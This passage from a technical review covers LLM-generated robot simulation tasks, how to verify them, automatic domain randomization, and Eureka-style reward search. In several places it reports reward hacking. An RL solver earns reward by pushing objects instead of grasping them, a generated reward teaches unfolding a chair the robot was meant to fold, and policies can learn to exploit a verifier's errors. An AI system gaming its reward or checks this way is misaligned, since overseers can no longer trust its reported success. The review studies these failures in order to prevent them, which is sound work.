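AnyTask has three solvers. The first writes a program, runs it many times in parallel and uses a vision-language model to suggest corrections from the recordings. The second uses reinforcement learning with generated rewards, and the third combines planning with learned skills. On more than 400 tasks, no solver was best at everything. RoboGen similarly did better with a choice of methods. The third solver completed a stacking task that required knocking an object over first, which the program-writing solver could not learn to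 do.

| Family | Program-writing solver, no corrections | With corrections | Any of the three solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 58% | 81% | 90% |
| Pick-and-place | 66% | 76% | 87% |
| Pushing | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| Stacking | 26% | 44% | 54% |
| Opening drawers | 0% | 0% | 33% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because Gong and colleagues count a task as solved once a solver succeeds in more than 10% of its attempts. That threshold is sensible for collecting demonstrations, since AnyTask discards the failures and simulated attempts take little computing time. On one graphics processor, it collected 500 demonstrations of 11 seconds each, about an hour and a half of robot movement, in 36 minutes.

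### What a policy gains from generated tasks

Wang, Ling and colleagues tested whether generated tasks help a policy with other tasks. When they had only a few demonstrations of each original task, adding related generated ones improved performance by more than 50%. They also trained policies on generated tasks and tested them on original tasks the policies had never practiced. Success rose with the number of training tasks and reached about 40%. A policy trained on the ten original tasks succeeded less than 5% of the time on generated ones.

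However, the new tasks were not very different from the old ones. The researchers chose training tasks whose code resembled that of the test tasks, and all of them involved the same basic movements. Pretraining on tasks written by people and by different language models led to similar improvements. The policy seems to benefit from having more related tasks, whoever writes them, and the advantage of using a language model is that it writes them quickly.

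Three of the projects went on to test their policies on real robots. The table gives average success rates.

| Training data | GenSim, 12 tasks | GenSim2, 8 tasks | AnyTask, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 27.5% | 36.3% | – |
| Real demonstrations and human-written simulated tasks | 39.2% | – | – |
| Generated simulation only | 0% | 42.5% | 44% |
| Generated simulation and real demonstrations | 62.5% | 57.5% | – |

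GenSim's policy did not work on the real arm until the researchers trained it further on 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task. After that training, the policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks scored 23 percentage points higher than one pretrained on the human-written tasks. A version pretrained on 50 generated tasks scored 46.7%. Because there were many more generated tasks than human-written ones, the comparison again measures the benefit of more tasks and doesn't show that GPT-4's tasks are better than a person's.

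GenSim2 and AnyTask worked without real demonstrations partly because their policies take only shape as input, in the form of point clouds without color, which differ less between simulation and reality than camera images do. In GenSim2's test, the policy trained only on simulated demonstrations had just five more successes in 80 attempts than the one trained only on real demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining 100 simulated and ten real demonstrations of each task brought 17 more successes than real data alone, a much more convincing gain. But the simulated demonstrations were of the same eight tasks used in the test, so the experiment supports producing demonstrations automatically and provides little evidence about the value of inventing new tasks.

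More data did not always help. GenSim2's policy opened a box in five of ten attempts after training on simulation alone, in two of ten after training on real demonstrations alone, and in none after training on both. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but a similar effect appeared in simulation. As Hua and colleagues trained a shared policy on more generated tasks, its success on four original tasks first fell and later rose.

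AnyTask's 44% is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't include a policy trained on real demonstrations or on hand-built simulations for comparison. Gong and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the eight tasks on 1,000 simulated demonstrations, then ran it 30 times on a real arm with the objects in new positions. The result is respectable for policies that had never seen real data, but it can't show a gain over either alternative. People also had to add a ready-made function for opening drawers before the program-writing solver could produce good demonstrations of the drawer tasks.

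AnyTask's simulated tests show that a successful demonstration may still be a poor one to copy. On lifting tasks that all three solvers could do, policies trained on the program-writing solver's demonstrations succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those trained on the reinforcement-learning solver's. In pick-and-place tasks, the reinforcement-learning solver had learned to earn its reward by pushing objects without picking them up.

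### Rooms by the hundred thousand

In most of these systems, the robot works at a table with a handful of objects, but two projects from 2026 concentrate on the surroundings. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates whole furnished rooms and houses from a written description. It first draws the floor plan, then adds furniture, items on the walls and ceiling, and finally small objects on shelves and tables. At each stage, one AI agent makes changes, another criticizes them, and a third decides whether to continue, accept the result or go back to an earlier version.

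SceneSmith generates most of its objects from scratch. It creates a picture of, say, a fruit bowl, turns it into a 3D shape and has a vision-language model estimate its weight and friction. Objects with doors or drawers, such as microwaves, still come from a library of hand-made models, because Pfaff and colleagues found that current generators can't reliably produce working joints. Finally, SceneSmith separates overlapping objects and simulates gravity until everything settles.

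The resulting rooms contain 71 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier methods. When the simulation starts, 96% of the objects stay where they are, compared with 8% to 61% for the earlier methods. In a study with 205 participants, people found SceneSmith's rooms more realistic in 92% of comparisons with other methods. But they showed no clear preference between these rooms and ones made without the critic, which cost 70% less but contained fewer objects.

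Pfaff and colleagues use the scenes to test policies, not to train them. They ran a simple pick-and-place policy and a deliberately weakened version in 100 generated scenes. An AI agent judged the results and agreed with human judges in 299 of 300 cases. The normal policy succeeded in 16% of the scenes and the weakened one in 12%. The researchers take this as proof that their test can distinguish better policies from worse ones, but a gap of four scenes in 100 is too small to prove that. They also conclude that building environments is no longer the main obstacle to training robots in simulation. Their results support this for the look and stability of rooms, but whether a robot learns more in them is still unknown.

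*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger, open collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects, with 42 million tested ways for a gripper to hold 48,000 of the objects. People designed 120 of the scenes by hand, and rule-based programs produced about half of the rest. A language model produced the remaining 110,000 from descriptions of places such as museums and cat cafés, often with a fictional person's taste to vary the style.

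These language-model scenes are the most varied but the least reliable for practice. In a test of whether doors, drawers and similar parts could move through most of their range, they passed 65% of the time, compared with 94% to 99% for the other scenes. The researchers traced most failures to the layout of the room rather than the simulator.

Kim and colleagues likewise use the collection mainly for testing. They tested existing policies, most of which had learned from real robots, on picking up, opening and closing things. The policies that did better in the simulated rooms also did better in reality, with a correlation of 0.96. The rooms are therefore realistic enough to rank policies, but training requires more realism. A simulator that makes every task somewhat too easy can still rank policies correctly, but a policy that trains in it may learn to depend on the simulator's errors.

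People chose the eight basic tasks in MolmoSpaces, such as picking up an object, opening a door or finding something in another room. A language model can read a description of a scene and chain these tasks into longer ones, such as opening a fridge, taking something out and putting it elsewhere. The model also assembles the test for success from ready-made checks. This approach makes the longer tasks easier to score, but limits them to combinations of steps that people have defined.

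## When a generated task is valid

Ready-made checks like those in MolmoSpaces give a language model few chances to get a success test wrong. In RoboGen, GenSim and AnyTask the model writes much more of the task, and no single check catches every mistake it can make. Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPlayground*, turn people's descriptions of block-building jobs into simulated tests for robots. They define a task as

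$$T = (\mathcal{A}, \rho_0, G, \ell, \mathcal{V})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of objects, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, $\ell$ the instruction and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of paraphrases of it. The function $G$ returns 1 for simulator states that count as success and 0 for all others.

In these terms, a generated task is valid if it meets four conditions. Its code runs. The robot has some way of getting from the starting states to one where $G = 1$. $G$ returns 1 exactly when the robot has done what $\ell$ describes. And the robot has something to learn from the task. (Safety is a separate test, which matters most once a task reaches a real robot.)

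### What each condition rules out

Errors in the code are the easiest to find, because the computer reports them. RoboPlayground scans each program for mistakes, compiles it, then creates the objects and samples starting states to see whether anything crashes. Faulty lines that rarely run are harder to catch. Wang, Xian and colleagues found RoboGen reward functions that used variables GPT-4 had never defined. If such a variable appears only in code that runs when the gripper is closed, training may go on for a long time before the program crashes.

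A generated task may run without errors and still be impossible. RoboGen proposed loading staples into a stapler, which requires two 3D models whose sizes match exactly, and its object search could hardly find such a pair. If a robot completes a task once, the task is solvable, but repeated failures may only mean that the robot's method is poor. RoboPlayground checks tasks without a robot by starting the simulation with the task already completed. If the task is to build a tower of blocks, the simulation starts with the finished tower and nothing touches it. The success test $G$ must return 1 once the blocks have settled and keep returning it. This catches towers that fall over, but it doesn't establish that a robot arm could build one. On its own, it would also accept a faulty $G$ that returns 1 for every state.

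In RoboGen, the reward for a chair-folding task instead rewarded unfolding, because GPT-4 misidentified the joint angles of a folded chair. The code ran, and a chair can unfold, so the arm could have earned more and more reward while learning the opposite of its instruction. The result would also have passed a success test that contained the same mistake.

Smaller mismatches are harder to spot. Wang, Ung and colleagues point out that two tests for the same sentence can give different results because they use different tolerances or check at different moments. Automatic repair can also introduce mismatches. When a task fails validation, RoboPlayground may move objects, relax geometric limits or rewrite part of $G$, and the goal-state test can't detect a $G$ that has become too lenient.

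Whether a task is worth learning depends on the robot as well as the task. No robot could learn anything from RoboGen's window task, because the window was already open. Less obviously, a well-made task may not be worth learning if the robot already completes it every time, or if it differs from earlier tasks only in its wording. Inspecting the task alone can't reveal either of these problems.

### Silent failures

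Even a sound task can produce bad training data. In *V-CAGE*, Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) use the term "silent failure" for a program that finishes without an error but doesn't achieve its goal, for instance because the object slipped from the gripper or the arm missed a switch by a few millimeters. A system that treats an error-free run as a success will store the failed attempt as a demonstration to copy. In a long task, the arm may also continue to later steps after the failure, such as moving to deliver a cup that it never picked up.

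In the January 2026 version of V-CAGE, a language model splits an instruction such as "get ready for work" into sub-tasks. The system keeps a sub-task's program only if it succeeds in more than half of its trial runs. While the robot performs the full sequence, Gemini 3, a vision-language model, looks at a picture taken after each sub-task and judges whether the robot has done it. A demonstration with $k$ sub-tasks enters the training data only if

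$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} \phi(I_i, T_i) = 1$$

where $\phi$ is Gemini's verdict, 1 or 0, on picture $I_i$ and sub-task $T_i$. A single 0 ends the attempt.

Policies trained on this data succeeded 64.6% of the time on average across 35 simulated tasks, compared with 46.9% for policies trained on data from a baseline that accepted every program that finished without errors. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the visual check, but the baseline also lacked their method for placing objects without conflicts, so the gain could come from either.

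The April 2026 version of *V-CAGE* tests the two parts separately. An image model rearranges a picture of the scene to suit the task, and the system moves the simulated objects to match. Going by the reported percentages, 79 of 105 sub-tasks succeeded at least once in these planned layouts, compared with 53 when the system placed objects at random. All nine sub-tasks inside a cabinet failed with random placement, but six succeeded with a planned layout. Many tasks that seemed impossible therefore failed only because of where the objects were placed.

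To test the visual check, the researchers counted how many finished demonstrations were correct in five long tasks. Without the check, the share ranged from 45% to 100%. Among demonstrations that Gemini approved, the share was 100% in every task. All these percentages are multiples of one-eleventh, so each batch may have contained only eleven demonstrations. If Gemini approved eleven per task, 55 correct approvals would still be compatible with an error rate of about 5%.

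Liu and colleagues don't report how many good demonstrations Gemini rejected. This matters a lot in long tasks, because if Gemini wrongly rejected one good step in ten, a correct ten-step demonstration would survive only 35% of the time. Gemini might also reject some kinds of good steps more often than others, such as those whose result is hidden behind the arm. The April experiments include no policy trained on unchecked data, so neither version shows how much the visual check alone improves a policy.

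In *Agentic Skill Discovery* (2024), a language model proposes tasks that suit the scene and writes a reward function and a success test for each. The robot then learns the tasks by reinforcement learning. If the model misreads a chair's joint, both may contain the same mistake and still agree with each other. In the journal version, *Agentic skill discovery*, Zhao, Weber and Wermter therefore have an independent vision-language model check images of the learned behavior, so the check doesn't depend on how the language model read the joint.

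### RoboLab's audit of 812 tasks

Having a language model read a task's code takes fewer resources than having a robot attempt the task. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that tests robot policies and can also generate new tasks. Automatic checks confirm that the code is valid, the task uses permitted objects, and anything meant to go into a container fits. If a check fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again.

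The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write 812 tasks for 59 scenes, then compare each instruction with the success conditions in the code. It scored whether the two agreed on the objects, quantities, spatial relations and goal, and whether the instruction was clear and the task feasible. The table gives the combined score, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks that o1 judged fully or partly aligned.

| Category | Score | Fully aligned | Partly aligned |
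|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("and", "or") | 0.97 | 91% | 9% |
| Recognition | 0.96 | 85% | 15% |
| Sorting | 0.94 | 86% | 14% |
| Spatial relations | 0.92 | 80% | 17% |
| Semantics | 0.89 | 72% | 27% |
| Counting | 0.87 | 60% | 38% |
| Color | 0.81 | 57% | 40% |
| All 812 tasks | 0.91 | 76% | 23% |

Only about 1% of the tasks were completely misaligned, but nearly 190 were only partly aligned, and their success tests may give wrong answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that conjunctions did well because they translate directly into code, while color words are hard to match to particular objects.

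The judge received only text, with no picture of the scene or recording of a robot at work, so it could easily miss a bowl out of the arm's reach or a wrong color in the object catalog. Because o1 had also written the tasks, the 0.91 measures how well o1's judgments match its own output. Yang and colleagues write that users still need to review generated tasks.

Grading tasks one at a time also does not reveal repetition. On average, the tasks for a scene used only 29% of the available types of success condition. The researchers think o1 mostly used the reliable ones, which probably raised the alignment scores. Many of the tasks may therefore teach much the same thing.

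### Scoring programs that keep a record

Replaying recorded attempts is a more demanding test of a success function than reading its code. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation*, used it on EmbodiedStudio, a system in which a coding agent writes the scene, the task, the robot's behavior and a scoring program, or rubric. The rubric is "stateful", meaning that it carries information from one moment to the next:

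$$(z_{t+1}, y_t) = R(T, f_t, z_t)$$

Here $f_t$ is the set of facts measured in the simulator at step $t$, such as positions and contacts, $z_t$ is what the rubric has stored so far, and $y_t$ is its output on progress and success. $T$ lists the objects that matter for the task. One task is to press a button and release it. Afterward the button looks the same as it did at the start, so no test of the final state can detect success. A stateful rubric can store the press and then check for the release.

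Zhao and Yang also used the methods from GenSim, RoboGen and RoboLab to produce scoring programs for the same 20 tabletop tasks. A language model that reviewed all the code found that RoboLab's programs attempted 94% of the requirements but implemented only 57% correctly, compared with 96% and 92% for EmbodiedStudio. The researchers then ran the programs on 120 recordings, 40 of successes and 80 of failures.

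| Method | Correct verdicts, of 120 | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 77 | 14 of 68 | 11 of 34 | 18 |
| RoboGen | 44 | 0 of 44 | 22 of 22 | 54 |
| RoboLab | 96 | 5 of 80 | 19 of 40 | 0 |
| EmbodiedStudio | 105 | 0 of 79 | 14 of 40 | 1 |

RoboGen's programs either did not run or rejected everything, so they never accepted a failure. EmbodiedStudio had an advantage in this comparison because its agent could debug its programs in the simulator and its designers made the recordings.

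RoboLab's method looked better in o1's audit than it did here, where it rejected nearly half of the real successes. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a slightly too tight tolerance is much easier to notice in a replay than in code. EmbodiedStudio was also too strict. Seven of its 14 wrong rejections came from requiring objects to be too still after the robot let go, and four from requiring tongs or a dustpan to touch every piece directly. This strictness is acceptable when filtering demonstrations, because throwing away a success wastes only computing time. In reinforcement learning, it would withhold reward from a robot that had done the job properly.

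### When the verifier makes the proposer's mistakes

Adding a verifier helps only to the extent that it catches the errors the proposer actually makes:

$$P(\text{fault remains}) = P(\text{proposer errs}) \times P(\text{verifier misses it} \mid \text{proposer errs})$$

About 12% of the RoboGen tasks that people inspected were faulty. A verifier that missed one fault in ten would bring this down to about 1%. But if the verifier was trained on the same text as the proposer, it may make the same mistakes, such as misreading how a chair's joint moves, and miss nearly every fault of that kind. GenSim takes three votes from GPT-4, which can cancel out random errors but not a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time.

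There is little direct evidence on shared mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol both generated and graded the scenes in Zhao and Yang's study, so the researchers had Gemini 4 Neon, a model from another company, grade 60 of them again. On three 100-point measures, including whether the scene matched the request, the two models' average scores differed by less than three points, and neither model scored higher on all three. They agreed less about visual quality, which Gemini graded more strictly. These results are somewhat reassuring about scenes, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison for scoring programs, and models from different companies can still share errors that come from similar training text.

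A verifier that uses the same language model as the task generator can be useful if it is given new information. EmbodiedStudio's internal reviewer uses the same model as the agent that builds the scenes, but it runs in a separate session and examines pictures and physical measurements. When the researchers removed the reviewer, the share of objects that stayed in place in a gravity test fell from 80% to 59%.

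One way to address shared mistakes is to rely on simulator state, which is exact and doesn't come from a language model. This approach worked well in the replay experiment. But a model still writes the code that interprets the state, and it can make mistakes there. The simulator's joint angle for the chair was correct, but GPT-4 misunderstood what it meant.

In *Real-Time Verification of Embodied Reasoning for Generative Skill Acquisition*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a verifier on the results of a robot's attempts at tasks. Their system generates several plans for a task, runs them in simulation, and labels a step as good if both the step and the whole attempt succeed. The verifier learns to predict these labels, so it can identify promising plans before they are run. It raised success rates by 24% on new tasks and 36% on familiar ones, and judged plans better than leading language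 models did. However, a language model also writes the success tests used to assign the labels, and errors in those tests can mislead the verifier. If a test counted an unfolded chair as folded, for example, the verifier would learn to prefer plans that unfold chairs.

Force and touch sensors could detect whether a latch has caught or a gripper is holding something, which a camera often can't see. None of these projects tested such sensors as verifiers. EmbodiedStudio's rubrics use contacts, but only simulated ones.

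Human spot checks have a better record. People found RoboGen's faulty tasks and confirmed that SceneSmith's visual judge was nearly always right. If a person inspects $n$ randomly chosen tasks and finds no faults, the true fault rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so it takes about 300 clean tasks to rule out a rate above 1%. Yang and colleagues report no such inspection of the tasks that o1 approved, though it would have directly measured the faults that o1 missed.

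A verifier that is accurate at first may also become less accurate during training, because a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to exploit its errors. Han and colleagues recommend keeping a separate, hidden test of outcomes that gives no feedback to the system being trained.

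## Varying the simulator automatically so that skills transfer to real robots

A policy trained on a generated task can fail on a real robot because of the sim-to-real gap, even if the task meets all four conditions for validity. Domain randomization, the usual remedy, varies the simulator during training. Since 2019, researchers have increasingly automated the choice of how much to vary it.

### What the policy maximizes

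*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines domain randomization as a search for the policy weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\eta}\left[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\right]$$

$\xi$ is one complete list of simulator settings, such as a friction of 0.8 and motors at 95% of their usual strength. Training draws these lists from the distribution $p_\eta$, where $\eta$ determines the distribution's shape, for example by setting the two ends of each range. $J(\pi_\theta;\xi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi_\theta$ under settings $\xi$. Traditionally, an engineer chooses $\eta$, then the learning algorithm finds $\theta$.

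If the ranges are too narrow, the policy learns to depend on details that hold only in the simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, measured this with a network that estimates the cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomized training images, its error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. Randomizing the lighting, cameras and materials changed these errors to 6.5° and 7.8°.

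Ranges that are too wide can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose a walking robot can't sense how slippery the floor is. Long strides earn 10 points on a dry floor and 0 on ice, while short strides earn 6 on either. If a share $q$ of the training floors are icy, long strides earn $10(1-q)$ on average, which is less than 6 once $q$ exceeds 0.4. The best policy then takes short strides even on dry floors. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of this effect and recommends measuring the robot's important properties first, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. Very wide ranges can also prevent learning altogether, because an untrained policy that makes the robot fall immediately in nearly every version of the simulator gets little useful feedback.

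### Automatic domain randomization

An OpenAI team had already trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation, but only after months of manually adjusting the ranges of the simulator's randomized parameters. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this work with an algorithm that draws each parameter's value uniformly between a lower and an upper bound and widens that range as the policy improves.

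1. Set both ends of each parameter to the value measured on the real hand, so that training begins in a single environment.
2. In some episodes, pick one parameter and one of its ends at random. Fix the parameter at that end, draw all the others from their ranges, run the policy, and store the number of successes in a buffer that belongs to that end.
3. In the remaining episodes, draw every parameter from its range and simply train.
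4. When a buffer holds enough results, average them and empty it. If the average reaches the upper threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is at or below the lower threshold, move the end inward. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Testing at the ends of a range matters because good results in the middle could otherwise hide failures there. The table shows one parameter, friction, over six updates, using invented numbers. The measured friction is 1.0, the step is 0.1, each buffer holds four episodes, and the thresholds are 10 and 20 successes.

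| Update | End tested | Successes | Average | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper, 1.0 | 22, 25, 19, 26 | 23 | 1.0–1.1 |
| 2 | Lower, 1.0 | 24, 21, 23, 20 | 22 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 3 | Upper, 1.1 | 18, 12, 16, 14 | 15 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 4 | Lower, 0.9 | 21, 24, 20, 23 | 22 | 0.8–1.1 |
| 5 | Lower, 0.8 | 11, 6, 9, 8 | 8.5 | 0.9–1.1 |
| 6 | Lower, 0.9 | 25, 22, 24, 21 | 23 | 0.8–1.1 |

At update 5 the simulated cube is too slippery for the policy, so the range shrinks. The policy keeps training and tries 0.8 again after update 6.

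### The block and the Rubik's Cube

Akkaya and colleagues first returned to the task of turning a block. Each attempt ended after 50 successful turns, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or took too long. The table gives the average number of successful turns per attempt. Each policy had ten attempts on the real hand.

| Ranges | Training time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
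| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger and longer run | – | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first three automatic policies are snapshots of a single run, so their ranges and training time grew together, and it's unclear from them which of the two helped. The two policies with 13.8 days of training are a fairer comparison, but the hand-set ranges dated from an earlier version of the robot and simulator, and nobody had retuned them. The team's old policy fell from an average of 18.8 successes to 4.0 on the updated hand. Part of the advantage of automatic ranges is therefore that they don't need retuning when the hardware changes.

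In another experiment, the researchers trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, taken from different stages of the algorithm's progress. Training took longer on wider ranges, and all these policies learned more slowly than one whose ranges grew during training. This test took place only in simulation, but it supports the idea that starting with narrow ranges makes wide ones learnable.

For the Rubik's Cube, an ordinary solving program chose the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. Every attempt used the same scramble, which takes 26 face turns to solve, the most that any scramble can require. In ten attempts, the best policy completed the first 15 turns six times and all 26 twice. It relied on sensors inside the cube to track the angles of the faces. With cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

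These results took several months of training on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, which amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team also improved the simulator and changed the network during those months, so wider ranges don't fully explain the results. After two weeks of training at a quarter of that scale, neither hand-set nor automatic ranges produced a policy that reached the halfway point.

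The policy's memory helped it avoid the excessive caution of the short-striding robot, because it could adapt to the physics of each trial instead of settling for one compromise across all of them. In 10,000 simulated trials, its time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds after the first flip, to roughly 4 seconds, as it adapted. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and had to adapt again.

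### When widening stops helping

*HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to four-legged robots. It divides the physics into seven groups, such as motor strength, mass and ground contact, and widens the range of one group at a time. A wider range counts as mastered only if the robot stays up for most of an episode, follows its speed commands, and still does nearly as well on the last range it mastered. If the attempt fails, HORIZON restores the policy saved before the attempt and can later try a smaller step. OpenAI's algorithm also narrows a range after poor results, but it keeps the policy weights learned on that range.

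A policy trained on the full ranges from the start never learned to stay up reliably. In a deliberately unrealistic test that changed all seven groups at once, the standard HORIZON policy succeeded 28.1% of the time, while a version that had widened only four groups succeeded 36.8% of the time. Bai and colleagues suggest that the other three groups were easy on their own and took training time away from useful combinations of the hard ones. Active Domain Randomization, an earlier adaptive method, scored 14.7%, but the researchers did not tune it for this test or give every method the same computing time.

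Randomization also can't cover an error for which the simulator has no setting. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding extra torque at each joint, but the simulator's equations dictate the form of that torque. Some real effects, such as complicated gear friction, don't fit that form. Their method instead generates the extra torques with small neural networks whose random weights change every episode. On a 100-kilogram humanoid, policies trained this way were more robust than those trained with ordinary randomization.

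### Searching for a reward function

Varying the physics helps little if the reward leads to bad movements. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to write and improve reward functions. The prompt contains a task description and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy with each. It then scores the policies with a fitness function supplied by people, such as a test of whether one hand has passed an object to the other.

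Eureka puts the best reward function back into the prompt, along with a record of how its individual terms and the fitness score changed during training. The fitness score alone can show that a reward worked badly, but not which term was responsible. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. Eureka runs five searches of five rounds each for every task, so it can try up to 400 reward functions.

Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. This is more impressive because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. However, Eureka made far more attempts than a person normally would, and selected its rewards with the same fitness functions used in the final comparison. People also chose every task, so Eureka automates only the training signal.

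### DrEureka

A real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, didn't walk at all when it ran a policy from plain Eureka. Eureka looks for high scores in simulation, which a simulated robot can get by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) therefore changed the reward prompt and also had GPT-4 choose how to randomize the simulator.

The new prompt includes a safety instruction that tells GPT-4 to reward stability and smooth movement along with the task. People could add safety terms to the reward afterward, but if the weights are wrong, the robot may become so cautious that it hardly moves. Putting the instruction in the prompt lets the search balance safety against speed. The instruction only discourages dangerous movements, while runtime limits can stop them.

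DrEureka next tests the resulting policy by changing one physical parameter at a time, leaving the others at their default values, and recording the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. For the Go1, these ranges included friction from 0 to 10 and motor strength from half to twice the normal level. GPT-4 then chooses which parameters to randomize and a range for each within the measured limits. It makes 16 such proposals, and DrEureka trains new policies on each.

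The test was to run along a five-meter track at a target speed of 2 meters per second. All rows below the first use DrEureka's reward function.

| Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 proposals | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Full measured ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
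| Random choice within measured ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's choice without measured ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

With human-chosen ranges, policies trained with DrEureka's reward were barely faster than those trained with the human one, so most of the gain in speed came from the randomization. Without the measurements, 15 of GPT-4's 16 proposals produced jerky and dangerous policies, many of which immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Ranges picked at random within the measured limits also did much worse than GPT-4's, so the measurements alone weren't enough. GPT-4 kept the range for bounciness low, for example, on the grounds that the task didn't involve bouncing.

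Training with the full measured ranges made the robot push too hard, which Ma and colleagues blame mainly on the very wide range for friction. DrEureka's method of measuring each range separately may also have contributed, because a policy that can handle either a slippery floor or weak motors may still fall when it meets both.

The average of the 16 proposals is a fairer summary than the best result, because DrEureka can't determine in simulation which policy will work best in reality. The researchers had to try them all on the robot. The human-designed policy had also learned to run at many speeds, while DrEureka's policies were trained only for this speed.

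In the second test, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The human design turned it 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and never dropped it. DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, also without a drop. Its average policy turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, so it was faster than the human design but less reliable.

DrEureka trained the Go1 to walk on top of a yoga ball, a task that had no human-designed training setup. The simulator couldn't model the soft, bouncy ball accurately. In the lab, with a strap to limit falls, the real robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average, and in some outdoor runs it lasted more than four minutes.

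### Obstacle courses written by a language model

DrEureka's ranges stay fixed during training and cover only physical properties. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o, a language model, to vary the terrain. The model writes programs that build obstacle courses for the Go1. Each course has a map of ground heights and eight points the robot must reach in order. A simple check removes courses with impossibly large height differences.

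Eurekaverse trains eight policies in parallel, each on its own set of courses. It then tests all eight on every course generated so far and continues from the best one. GPT-4o receives the courses that trained this policy and its performance statistics, and writes new variations. Five rounds take about a day on eight graphics processors. The resulting policy reached nearly two more points per course than one trained on human-designed terrain, on 20 test courses new to both.

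When GPT-4o got no feedback on the robot's performance and was told only to keep making the courses harder, the policy improved at first and then got worse. Training only on the first round's courses, only on the last round's, or on a deliberately varied collection also gave poorer results.

Eurekaverse's policy generally did better than the human-designed one on real obstacles, crossing gaps of up to 75 centimeters and climbing boxes more than 50 centimeters high. The human-designed policy damaged the robot on the ramp, and Liang and colleagues stopped testing it there.

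### Rebuilding the real scene

Measuring the real world reduces the uncertainty that randomization has to cover. *Physical AI* expresses this as

$$p(\xi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \xi)\,p(\xi)$$

where $D$ is a set of recorded movements of the real robot. Settings that reproduce the recordings become more probable, and whatever spread remains is a sensible range for randomization.

Building a simulated copy of a particular room used to take a lot of manual work. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) automates it from a single video. The system estimates depth, then cuts objects out of the picture one at a time, filling in the gap behind each before looking for the next. It generates a 3D shape for every object, fits it into the scene and adds joints to drawers and cabinets. A vision-language model estimates mass and friction from how things look, so SimFoundry copies a room's geometry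 more directly than its physics.

To check the copies, the researchers ran five types of policy on seven tasks, in simulation and on real robots. Success rates in the two settings had an average correlation of 0.911, and the policies ranked in almost the same order in both. The correlation for PolaRiS, an earlier reconstruction system, was more than 0.59 lower. However, this comparison left out the small amount of extra training on simulated images that PolaRiS normally gives policies.

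SimFoundry's training results are stronger evidence than its policy rankings, because a simulator that ranks policies well may still be a poor place to train them, as with MolmoSpaces' rooms. A policy trained from scratch on SimFoundry's data put a pot on a stove with a real two-armed robot in 99% of attempts. On a single-armed robot, another policy stacked dishes in every attempt. Neither training run included real demonstrations of the task, but the second policy started from $\pi_{0.5}$, which had already been trained on a lot of real robot data. Other tasks were harder. The success rate for putting away a marker was 60% after simulated training and 92% once the researchers added real demonstrations.

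SimFoundry also generates variations of a scene, called digital cousins. It can replace a mug with one of a different shape, rearrange the table, or have the vision-language model propose other tasks with the same objects. Training on different pots raised the real-world success rate with unfamiliar pots by 50 percentage points.

The proposed tasks had a more limited effect, because training on them carried over little to other tasks. The researchers took a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ already trained on this type of robot and trained it further on 13 generated tasks in one cluttered scene. Its real-world success rate on those tasks rose from 28% to 46%. On seven unpracticed tasks, its real-world success rate stayed at 26%, and its success rate in simulation fell from 37% to 33%.

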